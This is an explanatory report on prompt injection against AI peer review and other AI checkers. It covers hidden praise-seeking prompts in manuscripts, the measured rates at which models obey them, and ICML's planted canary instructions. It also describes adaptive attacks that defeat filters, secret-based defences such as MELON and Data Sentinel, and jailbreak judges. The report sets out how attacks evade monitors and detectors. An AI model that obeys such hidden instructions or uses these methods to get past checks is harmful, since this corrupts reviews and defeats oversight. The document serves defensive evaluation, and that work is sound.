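The bribery comparison fits these prompts better than the hot sauce one. A trap for dishonest reviewers only needs to reveal that they used AI, whereas a prompt that asks for praise helps its author whenever a reviewer breaks the rules, even if the reviewer is never caught. That help comes at the expense of other authors competing for the same places. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, examined 18 of the manuscripts. According to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted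 paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), Lin also thought that prompts consistently asking for positive judgements looked like attempts at influence.

ICML learned of the problem after it had chosen its 2025 papers. A preliminary search found a handful of hidden prompts in the accepted papers. The organisers did not reject these papers, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. They contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's board.

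The rules have since become stricter. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organisers to reject all of an author's submissions for one violation, even if some co-authors didn't know about it. This would cover cases like the one in the APA's article, where an author added the prompt without consulting the co-authors. Li, Xiong and colleagues note that ICLR's 2026 policy formally made hidden instructions to language models research misconduct.

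Hidden prompts have also appeared in journals. On 19 November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis announced that it had retracted a biomechanics paper by five academics at Northeast Forestry University in China. According to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, readers had found a prompt in white text in the paper's data availability statement. The academics confirmed that they had added it to the revised manuscript.

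Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes another hidden prompt, which Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found in a preprint's figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. He found it by searching Google Scholar for typical injection phrases and then searching the PDF for a single word. The journal version did not contain the prompt. Searches like Brown's find only familiar wording, so the known cases are a minimum.

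None of these discoveries shows that a prompt worked. Tomorrow's Publisher reports Lin's similar caution that a prompt's presence in a paper does not establish how often such prompts change the outcome. For a prompt to change the outcome, a reviewer must have given the paper to a language model, the model must have followed the hidden text, and the reviewer must have passed on the result. The first step is fairly common. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah, cites an estimate that AI assisted at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024. Experiments have measured the second step.

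### How often models obey

Li, Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once in its original form and once with a short instruction to write only a positive review, placed at the top and disguised with the altered font. The table gives the attack success rate, defined here as the share of papers originally scored below 8 out of 10 that scored higher with the instruction.

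| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.1% | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.4% | 52.6% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.0% | 59.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.8% | 46.2% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.2% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
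| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.1% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |

The twelfth model, Llama 3.3 70B, had scored so few papers below 8 (between about 8 and 20 per conference) that its percentages mean little.

The three GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted the hidden instructions, but the Gemini models raised their scores substantially. At each conference, more than 60% of the papers the Gemini models had scored low rose to at least 8, which the researchers treat as the acceptance level. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, was about as easy to influence as Gemini 2.5 Flash, from June 2025, so newer models were not always safer.

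The low figures at the bottom of the table may overstate how often those models followed the hidden instructions, because any change to a prompt can move a score a little and the experiment had no control version with harmless hidden text. For GPT-5.4-mini, the share of papers that reached 8 was zero at all three conferences, but this model had given almost no paper an 8 in the first place, so part of its apparent resistance may be due to harsh scoring.

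The injection affected scores more than comments. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 76.8% of the low-scored papers got a higher score, but only 48.6% got fewer negative remarks. In at least 28% of cases, the score rose without a drop in the number of criticisms. Kaneko's reworded abstracts produced a similar mismatch.

The researchers also tested variations of the attack on Gemini 3 Flash, using the ICLR 2023 papers. The wording mattered most, and repeating the instruction up to nine times brought no consistent gain. Placing the instruction at the bottom of the paper raised 91% of the scores, a larger share than placing it at the top, a quarter of the way down or in the middle. The main experiment placed its instruction at the top, so its results do not show the worst case, at least for this model.

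Sahoo and colleagues tested more techniques on fewer papers. They put each of their 15 injections in white one-point type in the corner of the last page, converted the PDF to plain text, and asked 13 models to score the paper from 0 to 5 on seven criteria. A total above 20 out of 35 counted as some form of acceptance. Eight open models, which anyone can download, reviewed 200 documents, and five commercial models reviewed 50 of these. Some of the documents were conference templates with no scientific content.

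The most effective technique for each model raised the share of documents accepted by 86 percentage points for Mistral Small and 82 for Gemma 3. The smallest rise among the open models was 35 points. Among the commercial models, the share rose by 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2 (a single document) for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the 15 techniques made GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini accept more documents. Some of GPT-5-mini's scores rose by almost two points on average, but not enough to change a decision.

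Hidden text that falsely claimed other researchers agreed on the paper's merit sometimes lowered the score. GPT-5's scores fell by about one point on average, and those of the open model Falcon 3 by about four. Another open model, Tülu 3, raised its scores by almost exactly the same amount, 7.21 points, for many different techniques, so it seems to have reacted more to the presence of strange text than to its content.

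The two studies agree about the GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 but differ sharply on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Injections succeeded against it in about three quarters of Li, Xiong and colleagues' cases, but no technique in the other study raised its acceptances by more than 4 points. The studies used different injections, review forms and measures of success, any of which could explain the gap. An operator therefore can't rely on a model's published result and has to test the whole tool, including its prompt and file conversion.

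Both studies used papers from computer science. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* tested the attack in medicine, using versions of one urology paper, some with deliberate flaws. Three older models reviewed them under neutral and strict prompts, with 30 runs per condition. Tomorrow's Publisher reports that with hidden text, recommendations to accept rose from none to nearly all in some conditions, and the models found fewer of the flaws. It also reports that strict prompts did not reliably help.

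### Other languages, and text that gives no orders

Search engineers use LLM judges to decide whether a passage is relevant to a query. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested two open models as judges on passages in eight languages. They added either an instruction to the judge or the words of the query to the passages, then counted how often each judge rated a passage as more relevant than human assessors had.

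Without any added text, this happened about 20% of the time with GPT-OSS-20B and 25% with Qwen3-32B. Instructions in English raised the rates to 69% and 54%. The effects of instructions in other languages varied widely. Russian instructions produced rates of 38% and 62%, while Swahili instructions had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B and raised Qwen3-32B's rate only to 35%. Planted query words had a smaller but more consistent effect, with rates of 25% to 31% for GPT-OSS-20B and 30% to 38% for Qwen3-32B across all eight languages.

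The team then tried PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected text before the judge reads it. The filter recognised instructions in every language, whereas a list of forbidden words would have to cover each one, and it brought the rates close to normal. It mostly missed planted query words, which contain no instructions and look like ordinary content. After the researchers told the filter to look for copied queries, it removed nearly all of them but still missed some reworded ones. Natural-looking passages that were irrelevant to the query also got through, producing rates of up to 35% with Qwen3-32B.

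The filter also damaged honest content. When a passage contained no clear injection, it sometimes deleted or changed legitimate text.

### Counterfactual evaluation

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the judge's behaviour instead of filtering for suspicious text. The test applies to judges that mark answers against an answer key, as in an exam or an AI competition.

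The test targets what the researchers call a blind attack, in which someone who doesn't know the right answer submits text that makes the judge pass it anyway. Let q be the question, s the submission and k the key, and let J(q, s, k) = 1 mean that the judge passes the submission. In a blind attack the verdict does not depend on the key, so for any two keys:

P[J(q, s, k₁) = 1] = P[J(q, s, k₂) = 1]

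An honest correct answer behaves differently, because it matches the real key and no other. The procedure uses this difference:

1. The judge marks the submission against the real key. If it fails, the answer is wrong and the process ends.
2. A language model supplies a false key that has nothing to do with the real one, such as "Penguin" for a question about a band.
3. The judge marks the submission again, with orders to treat the false key as the only correct answer.
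4. A submission that passes the first time and fails the second counts as correct. One that passes both times counts as an attack.

One test question asks which city held the 2002 Winter Olympics. The answer "Salt Lake City" passes with the real answer key and fails with a false one. The researchers tested an attack that submitted a slightly reworded version of the question as the answer. Judges often accepted it, whichever key they had.

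The researchers took 600 questions from six public datasets and prepared a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack for each. The next table shows how many of the 600 attacks and 600 correct answers each judge accepted, with ordinary marking alone and with the second marking added.

| Judge | Attacks accepted, ordinary | Attacks accepted, both markings | Correct answers accepted, ordinary | Correct answers accepted, both markings |
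|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 591 | 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 587 | 568 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 | 1 | 586 | 571 |
| Gemma 12B | 481 | 15 | 585 | 555 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 371 | 127 | 541 | 524 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 534 | 454 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 536 | 121 |

With the three strongest judges, the second marking stopped nearly every attack that ordinary marking had let through, and it rejected few correct answers. It worked much less well with weak judges, some of which failed to recognise a restated question or could not follow the instruction to treat a false answer as true. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few attacks only because it rejected almost everything, and it flagged 375 of the 600 correct answers as attacks.

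These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The ordinary prompt told the judge to pass a submission that "aligns with the question", which a restated question arguably does, so the prompt helped to create the weakness. The second prompt told the judge to pass such text even if it was a paraphrase, which made this attack easy to catch. The researchers did not run the full test on direct commands, because early trials suggested that modern models resisted them fairly well. They also did not test an attacker who knows about the second marking and writes text that works only when the key looks plausible.

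The method also has practical limits. A false key may match the submission by chance, so the researchers suggest comparing results from several false keys, which requires more calls to the model. A greater obstacle is that most review tools have no answer key. A conference can't replace the correct verdict on a new paper with a false one because it doesn't yet know which verdict is correct.

### Hidden prompts planted by the organisers

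Conferences can use the same weakness to catch reviewers who use AI. ICML said in 2025 that hidden prompts were acceptable if they were meant to detect this. In 2026 it put them into every submitted paper, as the organisers explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

ICML 2026 had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. The organisers assigned reviewers to Policy A only if they had chosen it or had said either was fine.

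To enforce the ban, the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. For each paper, they picked two at random and added a hidden instruction to the PDF for any language model to include both in its review. They searched each review written under Policy A for the two phrases assigned to that paper. A person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

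Choosing the phrases at random protects honest reviewers, whatever their writing style. If a human-written review happens to contain five phrases from the dictionary, the chance that both phrases the organisers picked for that paper are among those five is (5 × 4) / (170,000 × 169,999), or less than one in a billion. ICML puts the chance of even one such false match among all the reviews under Policy A at one in 10,000.

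The organisers found that 506 reviewers had broken the ban in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews. They deleted these reviews. Of these reviewers, 51 had broken the ban in more than half of their reviews, so the organisers removed them and deleted the rest of their reviews as well.

The organisers also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without completing their review. These papers belonged to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", people who review for the conference in connection with a submission of their own. The other 108 people caught were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. ICML's first announcement wrongly linked the papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected this on 26 March.

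The scheme is much better at avoiding false accusations than at finding every violation. The organisers say it is easy to get around and the method was public for almost the whole review period. It mainly catches reviewers who give the PDF to a chatbot and paste the output into the review form. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Nobody knows how many reviewers removed the phrases or rewrote the text, so 1% is a minimum.

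The method also relies on models following instructions in a document, which developers are training them not to do. Compliance was high in ICML's trials, whereas GPT-5.4 resisted in Li, Xiong and colleagues' experiment, probably because including a harmless phrase doesn't conflict with writing an honest review but obeying a demand for praise does. If models learn to ignore both kinds of instruction, the scheme will stop working.

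NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference of similar size, followed with its own hidden prompts in 2026. Its *Main Track Handbook* (2026) forbids reviewers to share submissions with any language model the conference has not approved. According to the *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), the main track is running an experiment with approved AI support, while the datasets track bans AI from reviewing altogether.

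The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) collects reactions from both sides. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University led the ICML effort as its scientific integrity chair and shared the method with NeurIPS. He calls hidden prompts "viable and feasible", pointing to the hundreds of reviewers caught at ICML. He also says he has hardly seen such strong support for anything in his years working on peer review, because people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI-generated text without making any effort.

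Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls the prompts a "poor mechanism". She accepts they may filter out some problematic submissions, but argues they won't solve the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much blame because they are "the visible point of failure". She found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's version of her own.

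ICML's results support Shah on the narrower question of whether the method can find people who break a rule they agreed to. They don't address Atito's objection, because catching these reviewers doesn't reduce the workload that may have led them to use AI, and someone else has to replace each deleted review. Atito's observation also bears on accuracy, because ICML's error rate would not apply to NeurIPS if NeurIPS asked for the same phrases in every paper instead of a random pair for each.

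Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objects that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the hidden prompts visible, and he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted one. He withdrew the rejection after finding prompts in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss them online. The NeurIPS committee says that it can't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. It tells reviewers who report a prompt not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who rejects the paper without reporting the prompt will not get that message.

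## Testing a checker against attackers who adapt

Most of the success rates in the previous section come from instructions that researchers wrote in advance and gave to every model. Operators often test their own checkers the same way, with a collection of known attacks. These tests show how a checker handles those attacks, but a real attacker whose text fails can write another. An adaptive attacker also changes the attack to suit how that checker works.

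### What a fixed test can show

Suppose an operator runs 100 known attacks against a checker and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to happen in 100 tries. If the true rate is p, the formula for repeated attempts puts the chance of no successes in n independent tries at (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

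(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails in all n independent tries, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If all of 100 tries fail, a true rate of up to about 3% is still compatible with the result. At 3%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 independent tries.

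A longer list of attacks lowers the limit, but only for attacks like those on the list. The rule holds only if past and future attacks are random draws from the same pool, and an attacker doesn't choose at random.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested Attention Tracker, a detector that measures whether a model's attention has shifted from the operator's instruction to something in the data. On 4,900 texts containing a standard injection, its miss rate rounded to zero, which would normally justify estimating the rate at well below 1%. The researchers then used the model's gradients to rewrite the attack until the detector's measurement looked normal. On 50 cases, the miss rate rose to 66% when they changed only the text leading into the injection, and to 96% when they could also change the injected instruction.

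A test can also be too narrow. StruQ trains a model to follow only the instructions in a designated part of its prompt. Its developers tested it mainly with one injected command and reported that a computer-optimised attack scored 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jia and colleagues used the same type of attack with a wide range of tasks, and it scored 0.80. When they adapted the attack to StruQ's design, it scored 1.00.

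### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

The largest test of this kind is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues published in October 2025. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero in their own tests.

All the attacks used the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one comes to working, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

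- A gradient method used the model's internals to choose replacement words. The researchers consider such methods unreliable for text and used this one against only one defence.
- A reinforcement learning method trained an attacking model by trial and error. The attacking model also received the section of each defence's paper that explained how the defence worked.
- A search method had a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per case.
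- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The attackers received a lot of feedback. In the search method, a separate model rated each attempt from 1 to 10 based on the target's response. Against filters, the feedback also included the filter's confidence score and whether it had raised an alarm. Human participants could watch the target's reasoning and actions live, although the organisers did not tell them which defence, if any, was in place.

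The next table gives the highest attack success rate that automated attacks reached against each defence, regardless of the underlying model. For most defences, this rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker found at least one text that worked.

| Type of defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, 99%; Prompt Sandwiching, 100%; RPO, 98% |
| Training on example attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
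| A separate filter | PromptGuard, 99%; Protect AI, 94%; Model Armor, 90%; PIGuard, 71% |
| A secret the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, every case; MELON, 95% |

The figures come from different benchmarks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. They also come from attackers with a large budget, using whichever method the researchers thought most likely to work. They show that someone can beat these defences, but not how often an ordinary attacker would.

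The filters are the closest to review tools, since each one reads content and decides whether it is safe. The researchers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model does office tasks with tools such as e-mail while an attacker plants text in the material the model reads. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the adaptive search for two of the models behind the filters, and shows how many ordinary tasks the system still completed.

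| Model and filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no filter | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| with PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| with Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| with Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no filter | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| with PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| with Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 61% |
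| with Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| with PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. It usually needed fewer than 100 queries to find its first success. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection.

PIGuard held up best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would keep its lead if its developers tuned it to an acceptable false alarm rate (the share of good content that it wrongly flags). Many successful attacks looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many real notes. The researchers still consider filters useful, though limited, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

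### Defences that rely on a secret

Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the submitted text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably diverted it from its task. The reinforcement learning attack found texts that redirected the main model but still let the detector repeat the key. It got past the defence in every case.

MELON runs the system twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral one, such as summarising a file. If the model takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the planted text. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker didn't know about the second run. An attacker that knew the design could write text that took effect only when the real request was present, which raised the success rate to 95%.

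Secrecy helped only a little, and it is easily lost, because the secret in MELON is the method itself, which its developers have published. Like MELON, the counterfactual test in the previous section depends on a second run, so MELON's result is a reason to try that test against an attacker who knows how it works.

### What the human attackers achieved

In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search method attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. But the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and most single attempts failed. Against MELON, for example, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any of the models.

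Which figure matters depends on the tool. A public chat filter may face hundreds of people who share successful tricks, so the attackers' collective result is more relevant to its operator. A small company's code reviewer may face one determined attacker at a time, so the result for a single attacker is more relevant.

### Tests from 2026

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from having more than one attempt. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. The attacker could submit up to 15 texts and saw the defender's reply to each. The defender started afresh every time, as a review tool often does with a new submission. After each attempt, a program checked whether the defender had broken a specific rule, which counted as a success for the attacker. The attack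 success rate is the share of contests with at least one success.

After one round, the rate was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. After 15 rounds it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and it was still rising. (Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the abstract on the website of ICML, where the paper appeared.)

Extra attempts alone would raise these rates, so the researchers also ran a comparison in which all attackers had 15 attempts but only some could see their earlier attempts and the replies. The attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests (36%), while those without it won none of 36. By the rule of three, zero wins in 36 contests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. That is still far below 36%, so most of the gain came from learning from earlier attempts.

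In one scenario, which resembles paper review, the attacker writes an author's rebuttal and tries to get the paper accepted, for instance by including a forged update to a reviewer's score. In a larger follow-up with Opus as the attacker, this attack succeeded against Gemini in 47 of 60 contests, against GPT-5.4 in one and against Opus in none. In another scenario, where the defender had to keep a password secret, Opus did worst, losing 38 of 60. An operator who chose a model by its average score could easily pick one that is weak at the operator's own task.

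*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for web agents, models that click and type on websites for a user. The attacker showed the agent a harmless-looking pop-up whose button led to a malicious page or download. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the file, granted a permission or typed into a fake sign-in form before the defence raised an alarm. Another model then revised each pop-up for up to 10 rounds, using a description of the defence and feedback from it.

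The adaptive attacks succeeded in 91.87% of runs on average for one type of agent and 91.99% for the other. This agrees with *The Attacker Moves Second*, but adaptation explains only part of the high success rates. The unrevised pop-ups already succeeded in at least 87% of runs against most defences, and about 90% of them worked on the agent, a fairly small model, when it had no defence. Adaptation made the biggest difference against SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, where success rose from 15.9% to 80.6% for one type of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% for the other.

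The unrevised pop-ups are also evidence against relying on old attacks. Several of the same defences had stopped nearly all the attacks in an earlier benchmark, whose pop-ups openly stated their malicious purpose. The new pop-ups hid their purpose and defeated most defences without revision.

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*. Their system, DPAgent, protects people from deceptive web designs, such as misleading cookie banners. It includes a filter that looks for signs that a page was generated or altered to mislead an AI system. The attackers knew the filter's general design but couldn't see its parameters, so they prepared their attacks on three surrogate models. Only 19.6% of the attacks passed the filter, and 8.4% both passed it and misled the detector behind it.

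### How access explains the differences

The next table puts these results beside what the attackers had to work with.

| Target | What the attacker had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker (Jia and colleagues) | The model's parameters | 66–96% missed |
| PIGuard (Nasr and colleagues) | The filter's score and alarm, up to 800 queries | 71% of cases |
| SnapGuard (Zhang and colleagues) | A description and the detector's measurements, up to 10 rounds | 78–81% of runs |
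| Three large models (Jain and colleagues) | The defender's replies, up to 15 rounds | 8–17% of contests |
| DPAgent's filter (Shi and colleagues) | Surrogate models only | 20% passed, 8% also misled the detector |

Attackers who could see the target's scores or internal measurements did best, and those who had to practise on something other than the target did much worse. Access can't explain the whole difference, because the targets also differed. The large models in the fourth row are probably harder to fool than a small filter, and their attackers were language models, which sometimes refuse to attack.

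Comparisons within one study are more reliable. Jain and colleagues resent the texts from 62 successful contests. The texts worked in 67.2% of trials against the original target but in only 11.8% against the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. An attacker without access to the target may therefore do better by practising on a model that is harder to attack.

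Some attacks carry over easily to other agents. When Zhang and colleagues tried their successful pop-ups on two other agents, the average success rate stayed between 84% and 95%. But only the agent changed, and each pop-up still faced the defence it had adapted to.

DPAgent's result holds only as long as attackers can't access the filter. Shi and colleagues excluded attackers who have the filter's parameters, reasoning that the deployed system does not expose those parameters. But the filter runs on the user's side, and Skylight's work on Cylance showed that attackers can find ways to bypass a checker that runs on their own computer.

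### When the scoring is wrong

Many of these tests need a second checker to decide whether an attack worked. If a jailbreak test produces thousands of chatbot answers, the testers usually have a model label each one as harmful or harmless. Errors in these labels change the reported success rate.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four such judges with human labels on 596 answers. One was a classifier trained for this task, and the other three were small general-purpose language models given a short set of criteria. In the next table, precision is the share of answers the judge called harmful that people also called harmful. Recall is the share of answers people called harmful that the judge caught. The fourth column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the attack success rate a tester using each judge would have reported. According to the human labels, the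 correct rate was 45%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate | Verdicts reversed by added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 100% |

The same answers could thus make a chatbot look badly broken or almost perfectly safe, depending on the judge. A judge with low recall is especially dangerous because it makes a weak defence look strong.

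The last column shows how easy the judges were to manipulate. Gao took harmful answers that each judge had labelled correctly and added innocent text around them, leaving the harmful part unchanged. A one-sentence refusal at the start reversed 39% to 88% of the language models' verdicts. The classifier resisted these additions, but a short suffix computed from its parameters changed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 80 to be still harmful.

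The three language models are small and open, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do much better. Two of the percentages in the last column are based on only 47 and 16 answers.

The classifier's good result also needs a caveat, because it comes from a dataset made to validate that classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier and three other judges on answers produced by attacks, using 6,642 human labels. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were often little better than guessing. In one comparison of plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for one chatbot and 58% for another. This sample was unusually hard because it included only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out most obvious refusals. A judge's accuracy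 in a full test would probably fall between the two studies' results.

A judge's errors can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Some attacks generate up to 10,000 variations of a request and count as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. With so many answers, the judge may flag one by mistake. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this method had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. Adding judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them chose the same wrong label.

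If testers know a judge's precision and recall, they can correct the total:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 53% × 0.835 / 0.974, or about 45%. The correction works here because all the numbers come from the same answers. Precision depends on how common harmful answers are, so testers need to measure it on a sample from their own test.

It is better not to use a judge when a program can record what happened. Zhang and colleagues used page addresses, the agent's actions and server logs instead. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which was justified because one of their attacking models had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times without beating the defence.

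Testers can easily record a review tool's verdict, but they also have to confirm that the content is still bad after the attacker has changed it. If a rewritten program passes review because its malicious part no longer works, the checker has made no mistake.

### The cost of strictness

An operator can lower the miss rate by making the checker stricter, but this usually raises the false alarm rate, and even a small rise matters a lot when attacks are rare.

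Suppose a tool checks 1,000,000 items, of which 0.1% are attacks. It detects 95% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

| | Attacks | Good items |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |

The tool raises 10,940 alarms, and only 8.7% of them are real. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need about 365 hours to review them all. A stricter setting that detects 99% of attacks but has a false alarm rate of 5% would catch 40 more attacks and raise 39,960 more false alarms, or almost 1,000 for each extra attack.

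Adaptive attackers worsen this tradeoff. If they reduce detection to 30%, the tool catches only 300 attacks, but honest users still set off 9,990 false alarms.

Retraining a checker on new attacks can have a similar drawback. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their own pop-ups, and it then stopped all the original versions. But its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The researchers did not report whether attackers could adapt to the retrained version.

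A summary score can hide a high rate of false alarms. Developers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher suspicion score than a random harmless text. The AUC measures how well the detector ranks texts, but the alarms users see also depend on the threshold for flagging a text. In tests by Jia and colleagues, an early version of PromptGuard had a seemingly good AUC of 0.92 but flagged 89% of the harmless texts.

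### What a test report should state

Nasr and colleagues point out that no experiment can prove a defence secure. A good test tries hard to break it and fails, so readers need to know how hard the testers tried. A credible report should state:

- which version of the whole tool the testers used, including the model, criteria, file conversion and alarm threshold, and whether they had developed it themselves;
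- what the attackers knew, what feedback they received, how many attempts they had and whether they could learn from earlier ones;
- which known attacks and which adaptive methods the testers tried, and whether skilled people took part with full details of the defence;
- the number of successes and attempts for each kind of content, with a margin of error, so that "0 of 100" appears as "up to 3% for attacks like these";
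- the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the same threshold, measured on the kind of content the tool will receive, with an estimate of how common attacks are;
- how the testers decided that an attack had worked and, if they used a judge, its precision and recall on a human-labelled sample and the result of at least one attempt to manipulate it.

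## What a review tool holds and why it is worth breaking into

The attacks described so far work through the content an attacker submits. Someone who breaks into the tool itself can gain much more than one favourable verdict, because a review tool collects sensitive material from everyone who uses it and often holds keys to their other systems.

### What the tool gathers

| What the tool holds | Examples | What an attacker could do with it |
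|---|---|---|
| Content under review | Private code, unpublished papers | Steal ideas, search the code for flaws |
| Users' prompts | Questions to a chatbot about health, money or work | Blackmail, spy on a company, sell to advertisers |
| Generated answers | Chatbot replies, written reviews, suggested fixes | Learn what the user asked and which documents the model drew on |
| Stored verdicts | Scores, reviewers' names, lists of unfixed faults | Put pressure on reviewers, attack a fault before its owner fixes it |
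| Credentials | Keys to code repositories and AI providers | Enter those systems with the tool's permissions |
| The checker's rules | Prompts, criteria, thresholds | Prepare content that will pass |

Thefts from similar systems give an idea of what this material is worth. HotCRP and OpenReview are websites that conferences use to collect papers and reviews, and an AI paper reviewer needs much of the same material. *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in HotCRP in January 2026 and downloaded about 500 papers submitted to CCS 2026, a computer security conference. The flaw gave any author access to other authors' documents but did not let them target a particular paper.

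Reviewers' names can be as valuable to an attacker as the papers. In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee each paper's review) for over 10,000 ICLR submissions, 45% of the total. ICLR (2025) says in its *Response to Security Incident* that outsiders then harassed several reviewers and offered them bribes. One person named reviewers in comments posted on 600 papers.

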